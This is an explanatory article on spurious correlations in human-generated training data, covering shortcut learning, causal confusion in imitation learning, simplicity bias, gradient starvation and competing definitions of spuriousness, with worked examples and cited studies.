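# Spurious correlations in human-generated training data and how to detect them

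## What a spurious correlation is and how machines learn from people

A machine-learning model is a program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. People often supply these examples by driving a car, diagnosing a patient or picking the better of two answers. A model can learn the person's skill from such records, but it can also learn something that merely tended to be present when the person got it right. Cows in photographs mostly stand on grass, so a model that sorts animal pictures may come to depend on the grass. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes image classifiers that do well on ordinary pictures of cows but fail when the cow stands on a beach.

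The link between grass and the answer "cow" is a spurious correlation. In a spurious correlation, a feature goes with the right answer or action in the training data but is not the reason for it, and the link can break elsewhere. A feature is any property of the input that a model could use, from the brightness of one pixel to the length of a paragraph. The feature in a spurious correlation, here the grass, is called the spurious cue. Much of the literature says "shortcut" when a model relies on such a cue. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) collects 124 spurious correlations that mislead models working with both images and text. For example, a model classes a person walking with ski poles as skiing, and a person near a lake as wet.

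### What people supply, and what a model predicts from it

A demonstration is a record of what an expert saw and did. In robotics, people steer robot arms by remote control while a computer logs the camera images and the movements. Allshire, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation*, released 3,553 hours of such demonstrations, divided into 134,806 episodes and covering 195 tasks that include folding boxes and pulling credit cards out of wallets. The simplest way to use demonstrations is behavioural cloning, which means training a model to predict the expert's action from the expert's observation. Training looks for a policy π, a rule from observations o to actions a, that makes the recorded actions as probable as possible, by minimising the average of −log π(a | o) over the recorded pairs. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026),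 demonstrations are attractive because they capture behaviour nobody can easily specify, like how firmly to grasp a wet cup.

Written answers can serve as demonstrations too. In instruction tuning, a language model trains on example answers to users' requests and learns to predict each answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

A label is a person's judgment about a single item, such as "cow", "pneumonia" or "positive review". A classifier learns to predict the label from the item, usually by assigning a probability to each possible label.

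Preference data are records of which of two model answers a person judged better. The rater gives no absolute grade, so a reward model, trained on these records to score answers, has to work the scores out from comparisons. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out the usual method, the Bradley-Terry model. If answers A and B have scores r_A and r_B, the probability that a rater prefers A is

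P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of being chosen, and a one-point lead gives the higher-scoring answer about a 73% chance. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible, and developers then use the scores to train another model. Any property that winning answers have more often than losing ones can therefore raise a score, whether or not it makes an answer better.

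People supply less of this material than they used to. According to Lambert (September 2026 edition), stronger models now write better instruction answers at scale than most people can. But leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive asset, and people are still needed to establish the correct answers for test sets. The models that write synthetic data also learned from people, so they can pass on human habits.

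### What ordinary training rewards

The same recipe underlies all of this. Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation, takes N examples with inputs x_i and human answers y_i, and searches for the model settings θ that minimise the average error

(1/N) Σ ℓ(f_θ(x_i), y_i),

where f_θ(x_i) is the model's prediction and ℓ is a penalty that grows as the prediction gets worse. Nothing in this sum concerns why an answer is right. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, makes the point with a standard test case, the sorting of birds into waterbirds and landbirds. The model receives pictures and labels but no account of what makes a bird a waterbird. If waterbirds mostly appear in front of water, a model that goes by the background has done what the training objective required.

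Some definitions are purely statistical. *UNMASK* (2026), a paper on text classifiers, counts a label y and an attribute a as spuriously correlated when P(Y = y | A = a) ≠ P(Y = y), that is, when knowing the attribute changes the probability of the label. This definition also includes genuine causes, since they change the probability too, so the inequality is better used to list candidates for spurious correlations. A model may also use only some of the cues in the data, which is why *UNMASK* follows its search of the data with a causal test of the model.

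### Seeing a value and setting it

We can tell a cause from a correlate by intervening, which means setting a variable to a chosen value, regardless of what would normally determine it, and observing what follows. Setting X to x is written do(X = x).

*The Effects of Interventions* (Pearl, Glymour and Jewell, 2016) uses a textbook example in which violent crime rises when ice cream sales rise. In a diagram of the example, one arrow runs from temperature (Z) to ice cream sales (X) and another from temperature to crime (Y), but no arrow connects X and Y. Temperature is a confounder, a third factor that influences both a feature and the outcome, making them move together. The expression P(Y | X = high) describes crime on days when sales happened to be high. Those are mostly hot days, so the figure is high. If a city shuts every ice cream shop, temperature no longer affects sales, so the arrow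 from Z to X disappears, while the arrow from Z to Y remains. Crime stays at its usual rate, so P(Y | do(X = low)) equals P(Y).

*A cubical formalisation of topos causal models* (2026) gives a minimal example in which a hidden coin U comes up 1 with probability p, and both X and Y copy it. Seeing X = 1 makes it certain that Y = 1, but setting X to 1 reveals nothing about the coin, so the probability that Y = 1 remains p. The difference between the two probabilities is 1 − p, which approaches the maximum of 1 as p approaches 0.

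Usually X has some real effect and a confounder distorts it. Pearl and colleagues work through figures for 700 patients, half of whom took a drug. About 78% of the takers recovered, against about 83% of the others, so the drug looks harmful. But women made up most of the takers, and in these data women recovered less often with or without it. Among men, 93% of takers and 87% of non-takers recovered; among women, 73% and 69%. To find what would happen if everyone took the drug, one weights each sex by its share of all the patients:

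P(Y | do(X = x)) = Σ_z P(Y | X = x, Z = z) P(Z = z).

The result is 83.2% with the drug and 78.2% without it. The raw comparison was misleading because it weighted each sex by its share among those who chose the treatment, P(Z = z | X = x).

A model that sees only who took the drug, and is trained in the ordinary way to predict recovery, will learn the raw recovery rates. These rates give good forecasts as long as patients keep choosing as they did before, but they become misleading when someone uses them to decide who gets the drug.

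### Five ways human data acquires spurious correlations

Lattimore and Ong (2018), in *A Primer on Causal Analysis*, start from Reichenbach's common cause principle, under which two variables are correlated because one causes the other or a third influences both. They add that, in practice, a correlation can also come from how someone selected the data, or appear by chance after testing too many hypotheses.

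1. The expert acts only when conditions are right. Chess masters sacrifice a queen when the sacrifice wins, so in their games a surrendered queen tends to precede victory. The confounder is the position on the board, which prompts the sacrifice and also decides the game.

2. The expert sees something the record omits. Drivers respond to the tail light of the car ahead, which drone footage of a highway does not capture, as Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, point out. Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, call such a variable a hidden confounder: it is present in the environment and missing from the demonstrations.

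3. The record contains an effect of the action, like a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. The light predicts braking very well and never causes it. de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, gave the resulting failure its usual name: causal confusion, in which an imitator acts on a correlate of the expert's action instead of its cause.

4. People collected the data differently for different classes. Technicians at different hospitals put a metal marker in slightly different places on chest X-rays, and a model for detecting pneumonia used the marker to tell the hospitals apart, then leaned on how common pneumonia was at each.

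5. Annotators and raters have habits. If raters tend to favour the longer of two answers, a reward model can learn to score length. Lambert lists verbosity among several known biases, alongside a liking for certain formatting, for flattery, and for answers that merely begin well.

These origins call for different remedies. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* separates correlations that exist in the world, like waterbirds near water, from those that sampling creates, like a photographer's signature that appears only on the waterbird pictures. Better data collection can remove the signature, but a perfectly accurate record of master chess would still contain the queen sacrifices, and an accurate dashboard video would still contain the light. More data does not help much either. Geirhos and colleagues note that such cues persist when a dataset grows by orders of magnitude,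 because the larger dataset usually has the same systematic bias.

### Why a good test score does not rule the problem out

Developers normally test a model on held-out data, which are examples set aside from the same source as the training data. This test works well for finding out whether the model can handle new items of the same sort. But if cows appear with grass in the training pictures, they will in the held-out pictures too.

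Geirhos and colleagues built a toy example in which a small neural network had to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit those images: classify by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), or by position. All three rules also fit held-out images made the same way, and the network scored well on them. When the researchers moved the shapes to other positions, its performance fell to random guessing because it had learned to classify by position.

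Real cues are rarely that perfect, and the average score then hides the model's failures. Suppose 95 of every 100 cows stand on grass and 95 of every 100 camels stand on sand. A model that looks only at the ground scores 95% on held-out pictures but gets every cow on sand wrong. Researchers therefore report worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the subgroup where the model does worst. That is usually the subgroup where the spurious cue is misleading, and in this example the accuracy there is zero. Another check uses a counterfactual example, which is a copy of an example with one feature changed, such as the same cow with sand pasted in behind it. Both checks require somebody to already suspect that the model relies on the ground.

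A developer who picks the model with the best score on held-out data may even be picking the one that relies more on the spurious feature. In *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, Bombari and Mondelli (2025) proved, for a class of regression models, a trade-off between how much a model relies on the spurious feature and its error on test data from the same distribution.

Distribution shift, a difference between the data a model trained on and the data it receives in use, exposes the cue. For a classifier, the shift might come from use in a new hospital. An imitator causes a shift by acting. De Haan and colleagues explain that in the demonstrations the expert chose every action and so shaped every later observation, but once the imitator takes over, its own actions shape what it observes, and correlations that depended on the expert's choices can fail. Testing on held-out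 demonstrations doesn't reveal this problem, because they all come from the expert.

Evidence from real robots suggests that the type of held-out score matters. Allshire and colleagues compared many saved versions of their models and found no significant correlation between loss (the quantity that training minimises) on held-out demonstrations and success on physical tasks. The distance between predicted and recorded actions on the same held-out data did track success, but offline scores still could not reliably predict success rates or show how a robot would fail. Nobody showed that spurious cues caused the mismatch, and other flaws in a policy could produce it.

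### Overfitting, label errors and correlates that hold

Testing on held-out data catches overfitting. An overfitted model has learned peculiarities of its training items, perhaps by memorising individual photographs, and does badly on new items from the same source. A model that relies on a spurious cue passes this test but fails when the source changes.

A label error is a wrong answer in the data, such as a camel marked "cow". A spurious correlation can exist even when every label is correct. Every cow in the grassy pictures really is a cow, so relabelling them would not remove the correlation. Label errors can also create a spurious correlation if they are systematic. If annotators regularly mislabel pictures that have some visible property, the property starts to predict the label, which makes their mistake a habit of the fifth kind above.

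Correlates that stay reliable are the hardest to classify. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) gives the example of tides and moonlight. The phase of the moon governs both the tidal range and the brightness of the night, and changing the tide would not change the light, so a statistician would call the correlation spurious. Yet a model that predicted tides from the brightness of the night might keep doing fairly well. A cue that doesn't cause the outcome is dangerous to a forecaster only if the link between them can break where the model will be used.

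Whether a correlation is spurious depends partly on what the model is for. If the task were to identify a bird's habitat, the water in the background would be the proper evidence and the bird's plumage would be the suspect cue. Bell and Wang read 287 machine-learning papers on spurious correlations and found that only 12 relied on a causal definition. Far more called a correlation spurious because it failed to generalise to new data (126 papers) or was irrelevant to the task (104), and some gave several reasons. They conclude that spuriousness mostly reflects what a developer wants from a model and is seldom a property of the data. That seems about right for a classifier that only describes pictures. It fits a model that imitates people less well, because whether a dashboard light makes a driver brake does not depend on what anyone wants, and a car that brakes only when the light is on will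 not stop for a pedestrian.

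## Why training data alone often cannot separate a cause from a correlate

In a recording of the drive with the dashboard light, both the light and whatever made the driver brake match the braking perfectly. The simplest version of this problem represents each of these two features as a single number.

### Two features that always agree

Let x be the cause and y the right answer, with y = x. Let s be a spurious cue that equals x throughout the training data. A linear model predicts

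ŷ = w₁x + w₂s,

and training has to find the weights w₁ and w₂. Because s = x, the prediction is (w₁ + w₂)x, so every pair with w₁ + w₂ = 1 fits perfectly. The pair (1, 0) uses only the cause, (0, 1) uses only the cue, and (5, −4) fits just as well. Held-out data and further examples from the same source only repeat that equation.

The training procedure therefore determines which pair of weights the model learns. Gradient descent starts from some initial weights and repeatedly moves them in the direction that reduces the error fastest. If both weights start at zero, they receive identical updates and stop at (1/2, 1/2), which is also the minimum-norm fit, the one with the smallest w₁² + w₂². If the cue flips in use, so that s = −x, this model's prediction becomes (w₁ − w₂)x, which is 0 for every input. A model that used only the cause would still be right, and one that used only the cue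 would predict −x.

The cue's units also affect how much the model relies on it, even though they have no bearing on what causes the outcome. If the cue is recorded on a scale three times larger, so that s = 3x, the minimum-norm weights become (0.1, 0.3). The cue then supplies nine tenths of the prediction, and when the cue's sign flips, the model predicts −0.8x.

*CIVIL* (Dai, Ramirez Sanchez et al., 2025), a paper on teaching robot arms, gives the general condition under which demonstrations cannot separate a cause from a correlate. In its running example, a coffee cup always stands beside a bowl during the demonstrations, so the robot may learn to reach for a spot next to the bowl. The recorded inputs form a matrix A, with one row per moment and one column per feature, and W is the human's true weights. If some nonzero V satisfies AV = 0, then A(W + V) = AW, so the weights W + V reproduce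 every demonstrated action. Such a V exists exactly when A lacks full column rank, meaning that some feature is an exact linear combination of the others. If there are two features and they are always equal, for example, V can be any nonzero multiple of (1, −1). Once somebody moves the bowl, the new inputs multiplied by V no longer give zero, and a robot using W + V acts incorrectly.

Dai and colleagues attribute this to any nonzero correlation between inputs, which is too strong. At a correlation of 0.99 the matrix still has full rank, and enough data would identify the right weights, though it may take a lot. In least-squares regression with noisy actions, a correlation of ρ between two features multiplies the variance of their estimated weights by 1/(1 − ρ²), which is about 50 when ρ = 0.99. Exact dependence always occurs when features outnumber recorded moments. A colour image of 224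 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 numbers, so a linear model working from raw pixels needs at least that many frames to determine its weights.

The same ambiguity can remain when someone looks inside the trained model. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, imagine a translation system whose training data include doctors, all of them male, and no other men. A neuron that activates for these doctors might represent "doctor" or "male", and no training example could show which.

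### Several causal diagrams, one set of records

A researcher who asks outright which variable causes which runs into the same limit. Suppose the brake pedal and the dashboard light are both on in 30% of frames and both off in the rest. An arrow from pedal to light would produce those figures. So would an arrow from light to pedal, or a hidden circuit driving both, since any joint distribution of two variables factors either way:

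P(X, Y) = P(X) P(Y | X) = P(Y) P(X | Y).

The diagrams differ only in what happens under an intervention, so more frames would not help to choose between them. If a mechanic switches the light on by hand, the pedal goes down with probability 1 if the light causes braking, and with probability 0.3 under the other two diagrams.

With three variables, passive data can rule out some causal diagrams. In the chain X → Z → Y, the reversed chain X ← Z ← Y and the common cause X ← Z → Y, X and Y are correlated but become independent among cases with the same Z, so these three diagrams cannot be told apart by observation. They can be distinguished from X → Z ← Y, where X and Y are independent overall but become correlated among cases with the same Z. Causal discovery algorithms use such patterns to discard diagrams, but often several remain that fit the data equally well. Even discarding diagrams requires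 assumptions, typically that no confounder is missing from the data and that no independence arose by coincidence.

### What breaks the tie

An intervention is the most direct remedy. In the linear example, a single case with s = −x and y = x adds the equation w₁ − w₂ = 1, which leaves (w₁, w₂) = (1, 0) as the only perfect fit.

Several data sources together can separate the cause from the correlate without anyone intervening. If s = x in one source and s = 2x in another, a perfect fit to both requires w₁ + w₂ = 1 and w₁ + 2w₂ = 1, so w₂ must be 0. *Invariant Language Modeling* (2021) describes the underlying principle of learning only relationships that stay the same across training environments, and points out that text already comes divided into encyclopaedias, news, social media and film subtitles. Invariant risk minimisation, a training method built on this principle, needs sources in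 which the cue's link to the answer varies, and those can be hard to find. *UNMASK* notes that a spurious pattern is rarely absent from a comparison dataset produced by the same annotation procedure.

Knowing the causal structure also helps separate a cause from a correlate. Someone who knows that the bowl is irrelevant can set its weight to zero. Dai and colleagues let teachers convey roughly this kind of knowledge by sticking markers on the relevant objects and naming them aloud. Time order helps too, because the brake light comes on after the pedal moves and so cannot have caused that press. But drivers hold the brake for many frames, so the light in one frame still predicts braking in the next, and an imitator trained only to predict will use it.

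### Why training often settles on the cue anyway

When a cue occasionally fails, as with the few cows on sand, the exceptions contain the information needed to distinguish the cue from the cause. Models trained in the ordinary way often rely on the cue anyway.

Sometimes a spurious cue predicts the training labels better than the cause does. Colored MNIST is a standard test in which a model sorts handwritten digits into low (0 to 4) and high (5 to 9). Its designers made a quarter of the labels wrong, so a digit's shape predicts the label at most 75% of the time, and then tinted the digits so that colour matched the label 80% to 90% of the time. *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki et al., 2020) reports that an ordinarily trained network scored 23.7% when the colours were reversed, while one trained on grey images scored 73.0%. The optimiser worked correctly, because relying on colour gave a lower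 average error on the training data. Human data have this form whenever the cause is hard to make out and the cue is clear, as with a pedestrian at dusk and a bright light on the dashboard.

Networks also rely on cues that predict no better than the cause. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, traced this to simplicity, measured by how many straight pieces a decision boundary needs. A simple feature needs one piece, while a "5-slab" feature, in which the classes alternate across five bands, needs four. They trained networks on data with both kinds of feature, each fully predictive, then shuffled one kind at a time between examples. Accuracy fell to chance when they shuffled the simple feature, but shuffling the complex ones did not affect it, even when there were 249 of them and only one simple feature. In another experiment, each image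 combined a handwritten 0 or 1 with a photograph of a car or a truck. The networks used only the digit, although a network trained on the photographs alone reached 95.4% accuracy.

Even when a simple feature was right only 95% of the time and complex features were always right, the networks ignored the complex features and scored about 95% on test data. Shah and colleagues also proved a version of this result for a network with one hidden layer. They hypothesize that spurious cues in real datasets tend to be the simple features.

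Later work has both supported and qualified this bias. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, observed that the early demonstrations used semi-synthetic data because there was no general definition of a feature, and they proposed a definition for networks with one hidden layer. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) found that networks classifying textures learned from a few broad, smooth patterns even though the many fine patterns were more predictive.

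Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, explain when networks stop favoring simple rules. They treat learning as compression, in which a model minimizes the bits needed to describe its rule plus the bits needed to correct the rule's bad predictions. If a complex rule takes 1,000 more bits to describe than a simple one but saves a tenth of a bit per example, it gives a shorter total beyond 10,000 examples. Networks on their benchmark moved from simple shortcuts to complex features in the predicted order as the data grew. On this account, more data helps only if the simple cue sometimes errs, because a complex rule saves no bits over a cue that is always right, as in the linear example.

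Simplicity is one of several things that make a cue easy to use. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish a feature's predictivity, how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, how easily a model can extract it. When they amplified the less predictive of two features 64-fold, their networks over-relied on it, even though it was right 85% of the time and the other was right 90% of the time. Deeper networks over-relied on it more. An image classifier likewise leaned towards the larger of two coloured shapes even when the smaller one was more informative, which may partly explain why backgrounds mislead models so often. Predictivity and availability are not fully independent, however. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) measured higher availability for cues that correlated more strongly with the label.

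#### Gradient starvation

Pezeshki and colleagues attribute the problem to the training signal. Classifiers usually train on the cross-entropy loss, log(1 + e^−m), where m is the model's score for the right answer, positive when the model is right. An example's effect on the weight updates is proportional to 1/(1 + e^m), which is 0.5 when m = 0, about 0.05 when m = 3 and under 0.01 when m = 5. Once the model has used the spurious cue to raise an example's score, that example contributes almost nothing further to training, even though it also contains the cause. This effect is called "gradient starvation", a term from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018).

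In the formal definition, c_i is the strength of feature i in the training data and z_j* is the trained network's response to feature j. Feature i starves feature j if

dz_j* / d(c_i²) < 0,

so that strengthening one feature weakens the response to the other. Pezeshki and colleagues proved that the stronger of two coupled features has this effect on the weaker. The proof assumes two classes, two weakly coupled features and a network so wide that its output is nearly linear in its parameters. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* adds that the proof concerns the end of training and does not explicitly show gradients shrinking along the way.

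The experiments make the mechanism more credible. When Pezeshki and colleagues added a penalty on large outputs, accuracy on the reversed colours rose from 23.7% to 68.4% without any change to the training images. The penalised network had also learned colour, since it did as badly as the ordinary one when shown colour alone. The images therefore contained useful information about shape that ordinary training had not used. However, the researchers tuned the penalty on the test condition, which a developer facing an unknown shift cannot do.

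They give the example of a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every diagram. A network that follows the arrows makes no errors on the book, so it can fit the training data without learning chess. They consider this failure to learn chess the real problem. But learning both chess and the arrows would not fully solve it. A model with weights (1/2, 1/2) uses both features, yet it still predicts 0 when the cue flips because the two features cancel out.

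A training method that learns features more evenly can also hurt performance. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compared stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the weights from small batches of examples, with Muon, an optimiser that spreads learning more uniformly. Muon did better when the spurious pixel was bright, but SGD did better when it was faint, because SGD's simplicity bias kept the network relying on the digit.

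#### Margins

*Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) studies why models fail even when the cause predicts the label perfectly through a linear boundary and the cue is sometimes wrong. The smallest such task has four kinds of point. The cause equals the label, ±1, and the cue is +B or −B, matching the label's sign with probability p. Given unlimited time, gradient descent on such data approaches the max-margin classifier, which has the smallest weights that give every example a score of at least 1 for the right answer. If w₁ is the weight on the cause and w₂ the weight on the cue, points where the cue agrees with the label require w₁ + Bw₂ ≥ 1, and points where it disagrees require w₁ − Bw₂ ≥ 1. The smallest weights that satisfy both are w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0, so the max-margin classifier ignores the cue, however rare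 the disagreements are.

Real classifiers use the cue even when the cause would suffice, and Nagarajan and colleagues found two reasons. One is geometric. Real cows vary, and the researchers observed, without explaining it, that separating more examples takes larger weights. A classifier can therefore keep its weights smaller by classifying the majority by the cue and adding a small correction for the exceptions. Let r be the size of the weights needed to classify only the exceptions by the cause, divided by the size needed to classify everything by the cause. With B = 1, the cue's weight lies between 1 − 2√r and 1/r − 1, so it is at least 0.6 when r = 0.04 and zero when r = 1.

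The other reason is that training takes a long time to undo early reliance on the cue. Early updates increase the cue's weight in proportion to (2p − 1)B, and later training reduces the model's relative reliance on the cue only as 1/ln t, where t is training time. Halving that reliance requires squaring the training time, for instance from 1,000 steps to a million. To isolate this effect in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues took a balanced dataset and copied the majority examples until they outnumbered the exceptions ten to one. The networks relied on the cue more, even though copying leaves the geometry of the data unchanged.

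Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) showed in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* that, contrary to a common belief, a model can learn a shortcut even when it has fewer parameters than training examples. They trained a linear model on 1,000 examples with 300 inputs each: a cause that always equalled the label, a cue ten times larger that agreed with the label 90% of the time, and 298 inputs of noise. The model fitted every training example, but its accuracy was below 40% on data where the cue agreed with the label only 10% of the time. It had used the cue to classify most training examples and the noise to memorise the exceptions. Puli and colleagues proved that a model that gave the correct label the same score on every example would have used the cause alone, so the data contained enough information to separate the cause from the cue.

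Hermann and colleagues found linear models nearly free of this bias. This apparent contradiction probably arose because the classes in their data overlapped. One set of weights was therefore best, and a linear model can offset a cue's larger scale with a smaller weight. Scale matters when many sets of weights fit the data perfectly, as in Puli and colleagues' work and the cup and bowl example.

In a simplified model, *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) derives that a network learns a spurious cue before the cause exactly when β_s(2α − 1) > β_c, where β_s and β_c are the strengths of the cue and the cause and α is the share of examples in which the cue is right. The cue must be about 11% stronger than the cause at α = 0.95, and twice as strong at α = 0.75. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves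 that a nonlinear network with unmodified training favors the shortcut on XOR, a task where the label depends on whether two inputs agree. It also calls the assumptions behind many remedies "tenuous", including the assumption that spurious features are always simpler or quicker to learn. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports no known generic solution to simplicity bias. It proposes retraining with the features already learned blocked off, but does not test this on larger networks.

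### What counts as spurious

Researchers who work on text disagree about which correlations count as spurious. For example, the sentence "the pizza was amazing" might be labelled positive in a set of reviews where both "pizza" and "amazing" tend to appear with praise.

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, would count both words as artefacts. They hold that in a task requiring language understanding, no single word should give any information about the label, so with two labels P(y | word) should be 1/2. A competent reader knows that "amazing" can appear in a negated or sarcastic sentence. The word's link with praise reflects what reviewers tend to write, so a system that relies on it has not shown that it understands language.

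Gardner and colleagues also model how people create such links. Suppose a writer draws examples from an unbiased pool but discards a fraction r of the negative ones containing "amazing". The positive share of the remaining "amazing" examples is 1/(2 − r), so r = 0.5 raises it from 50% to 67%. Collecting more data the same way doesn't change this share but makes the bias easier to detect. This definition is useful because anyone can apply it by counting. The test statistic is z = (p̂ − 0.5)/√(0.25/n), where p̂ is the observed share and n is the number of occurrences. A word whose examples are positive 60% of the time gives z = 2 in 100 occurrences and z = 20 in 10,000.

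In *Informativeness and Invariance*, the source of the pizza sentence, Eisenstein (2022) objects that counting does not distinguish words that affect the label from words that only correlate with it. Changing "pizza" to "movie" leaves the sentiment the same, but changing "amazing" to "greasy" reverses it. In Eisenstein's toy grammar, sentences about pizza are positive with probability (1 + α)/2, which is 80% when α = 0.6, so "pizza" is informative even though changing it does not affect the label. A word can also affect the label without predicting it. If reviewers write "was amazing", "wasn't amazing", "was terrible" and "wasn't terrible" equally often, neither the verb nor the adjective alone predicts the sentiment, and the data pass the counting test. Yet changing either one flips the sentiment, as in the XOR task.

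Eisenstein concludes that the artefacts worth removing are words that predict a label even though the label does not depend on them. In sentiment classification, "pizza" is spurious by this standard, but "amazing" is not. Applying the standard requires knowledge of the task, because word counts do not show whether a label depends on a word.

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, define the requirement as a property of the model. Let Z be something that should not affect the prediction, and let X(z) be the text as it would have been with Z set to z. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant to Z if f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′. If Z is the food, for example, changing the sentence to "the sushi was amazing" should not change the model's score. The analyst chooses Z to suit the task. If the model has to predict how many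 readers will vote a review helpful, the analyst may decide that sentiment, and therefore the word "amazing", should not affect the prediction.

We cannot observe how a real pizza review would have read if it had been about sushi, so ordinary data cannot confirm that a model's score would stay the same if only the type of food, Z, changed. Veitch and colleagues derive weaker conditions that can be checked in data, and these depend on the causal diagram. When the label causes the text, as when a reviewer's opinion shapes the review, an invariant model's scores must be independent of Z among reviews with the same label. When the text causes the label, as when a review earns helpful votes, and a confounder links Z to the votes, the scores must be independent of Z overall. The two conditions generally conflict, and enforcing the wrong one may fail to produce invariance or may discard useful information.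 A developer therefore needs to know the direction of causation, and observational data may not reveal it.

The word "not" doesn't fit any of these definitions well. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) sorts features by two probabilities. Necessity is the chance that the label would change if the feature were different. Sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to an example with another label would produce the label in question. "Pizza" is low on both, so it is irrelevant. In "the pizza was not amazing", "not" is necessary for the negative label, but adding it to a sentence does not reliably make the sentence negative. Joshi and colleagues call a feature spurious to the extent that it is insufficient, and concede that, read strictly, this definition could make every word spurious.

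The distinction between irrelevant and necessary features changes how one tests a model. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) separates invariance tests, which change something irrelevant and check that the prediction stays the same, from sensitivity tests, which make the smallest change that should alter the prediction. An invariance test suits an irrelevant word like "pizza" but would wrongly penalise a model for responding to "not". A word can also have both a causal and a spurious link to the label. In datasets where the task is to judge whether one sentence contradicts another, "not" often creates a real contradiction, but the crowdworkers who wrote the examples also overused it when writing contradictions. When Joshi and colleagues erased necessary features of this kind from a model's internal representation, its performance dropped significantly.

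## What goes wrong when the expert knows more than the learner

The training data may not include the reason for an expert's action. For example, a trader may act on a private tip, or a driver may brake for a horn that the camera cannot pick up. A model that imitates them has to guess the missing information. A sequence model, which predicts each item from the items before it, can then mistake its own guess for evidence of what the expert knew.

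### The prize and the frog

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains this mistake with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. The prize is equally likely to be in either box. Let θ be the number of the box with the prize, a the box someone opens, and o what they find. The expert knows θ and always opens the box with the prize. A model then trains on records of a and o, which leave out θ.

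Half of the records begin with box 1, because

P(a = 1) = P(a = 1 | θ = 1) P(θ = 1) + P(a = 1 | θ = 2) P(θ = 2) = 1 × ½ + 0 × ½ = ½.

Once the expert opens box 1, Bayes' rule gives the location of the prize:

P(θ = 1 | a = 1) = P(a = 1 | θ = 1) P(θ = 1) / P(a = 1) = (1 × ½) / ½ = 1.

So P(prize | a = 1) = 1. As a forecast about the expert this is correct, since every record ends with a prize.

Now suppose the model samples a box from P(a), which amounts to tossing a coin, and gets box 1. If it puts that choice into the same formula, it again predicts a prize with probability 1. It would predict the same for box 2, but the true chance of a prize is ½ with either box.

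The formula works for the expert because the prize's location determined the expert's choice. It had no influence on the coin. In causal terms θ is a confounder of a and o, and the model's draw is an intervention that removes the arrow from θ to a. The correct calculation is therefore

P(θ = 1 | do(a = 1)) = P(θ = 1) = ½,

P(prize | do(a = 1)) = 1 × ½ + 0 × ½ = ½.

After the box is open, the model can learn from what was inside. The calculations without and with the correction differ by one factor:

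- without: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) P(a | θ) P(o | θ, a)
- with: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) P(o | θ, a)

The correction drops P(a | θ), the term that would treat the model's choice as evidence, as if the expert had made it. Suppose the model opens box 1 and finds the frog. The corrected formula puts the prize in box 2 with certainty. The uncorrected formula gives both boxes a weight of zero, because the expert never opened a box with a frog in it, so it yields no prediction.

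When the expert sometimes errs, the uncorrected model still yields predictions, but they can be badly wrong. Ortega and colleagues' second example is a slot machine with five arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert pulls the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose the model pulls arm 3 and wins nothing. It treats the pull as the expert's, which multiplies the odds that arm 3 is best, relative to any other arm, by 0.6/0.1 = 6. The loss multiplies those odds by only 0.25/0.75 = 1/3. The odds therefore double, and the probability that arm 3 is best rises from 20% to 33%, when the loss should have lowered it to about 8%. Each further loss on arm 3 doubles the odds again, so losing can't move the model off that arm.

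Ortega and colleagues published three simulated 20-round runs of each version. Without the correction, the agent settled on a wrong arm in two of the three runs, and in one of those it pulled that arm in 19 rounds and won five times. With the correction, the agent was mostly pulling the best arm by the end of all three runs.

### Training data that supplies the correction

Over several steps, an imitator should draw its next action from

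P(a_{t+1} | do(a_1, …, a_t), o_1, …, o_t),

with its own past actions entered as interventions and everything it observed entered as ordinary evidence. Behavioural cloning on recorded histories estimates the same expression without the "do".

Ortega and colleagues show that a model can learn the corrected version if an expert who knows θ labels the model's own attempts, a method they call counterfactual teaching. The model takes an action, and the episode continues from there. The expert then reveals what they would have done at that point, and the model's loss is −log of the probability it had given to the expert's action. In these data, the model's earlier actions were its own samples, so they carry no information about θ beyond what the model had already observed, and training doesn't teach the model to treat them as further evidence about θ.

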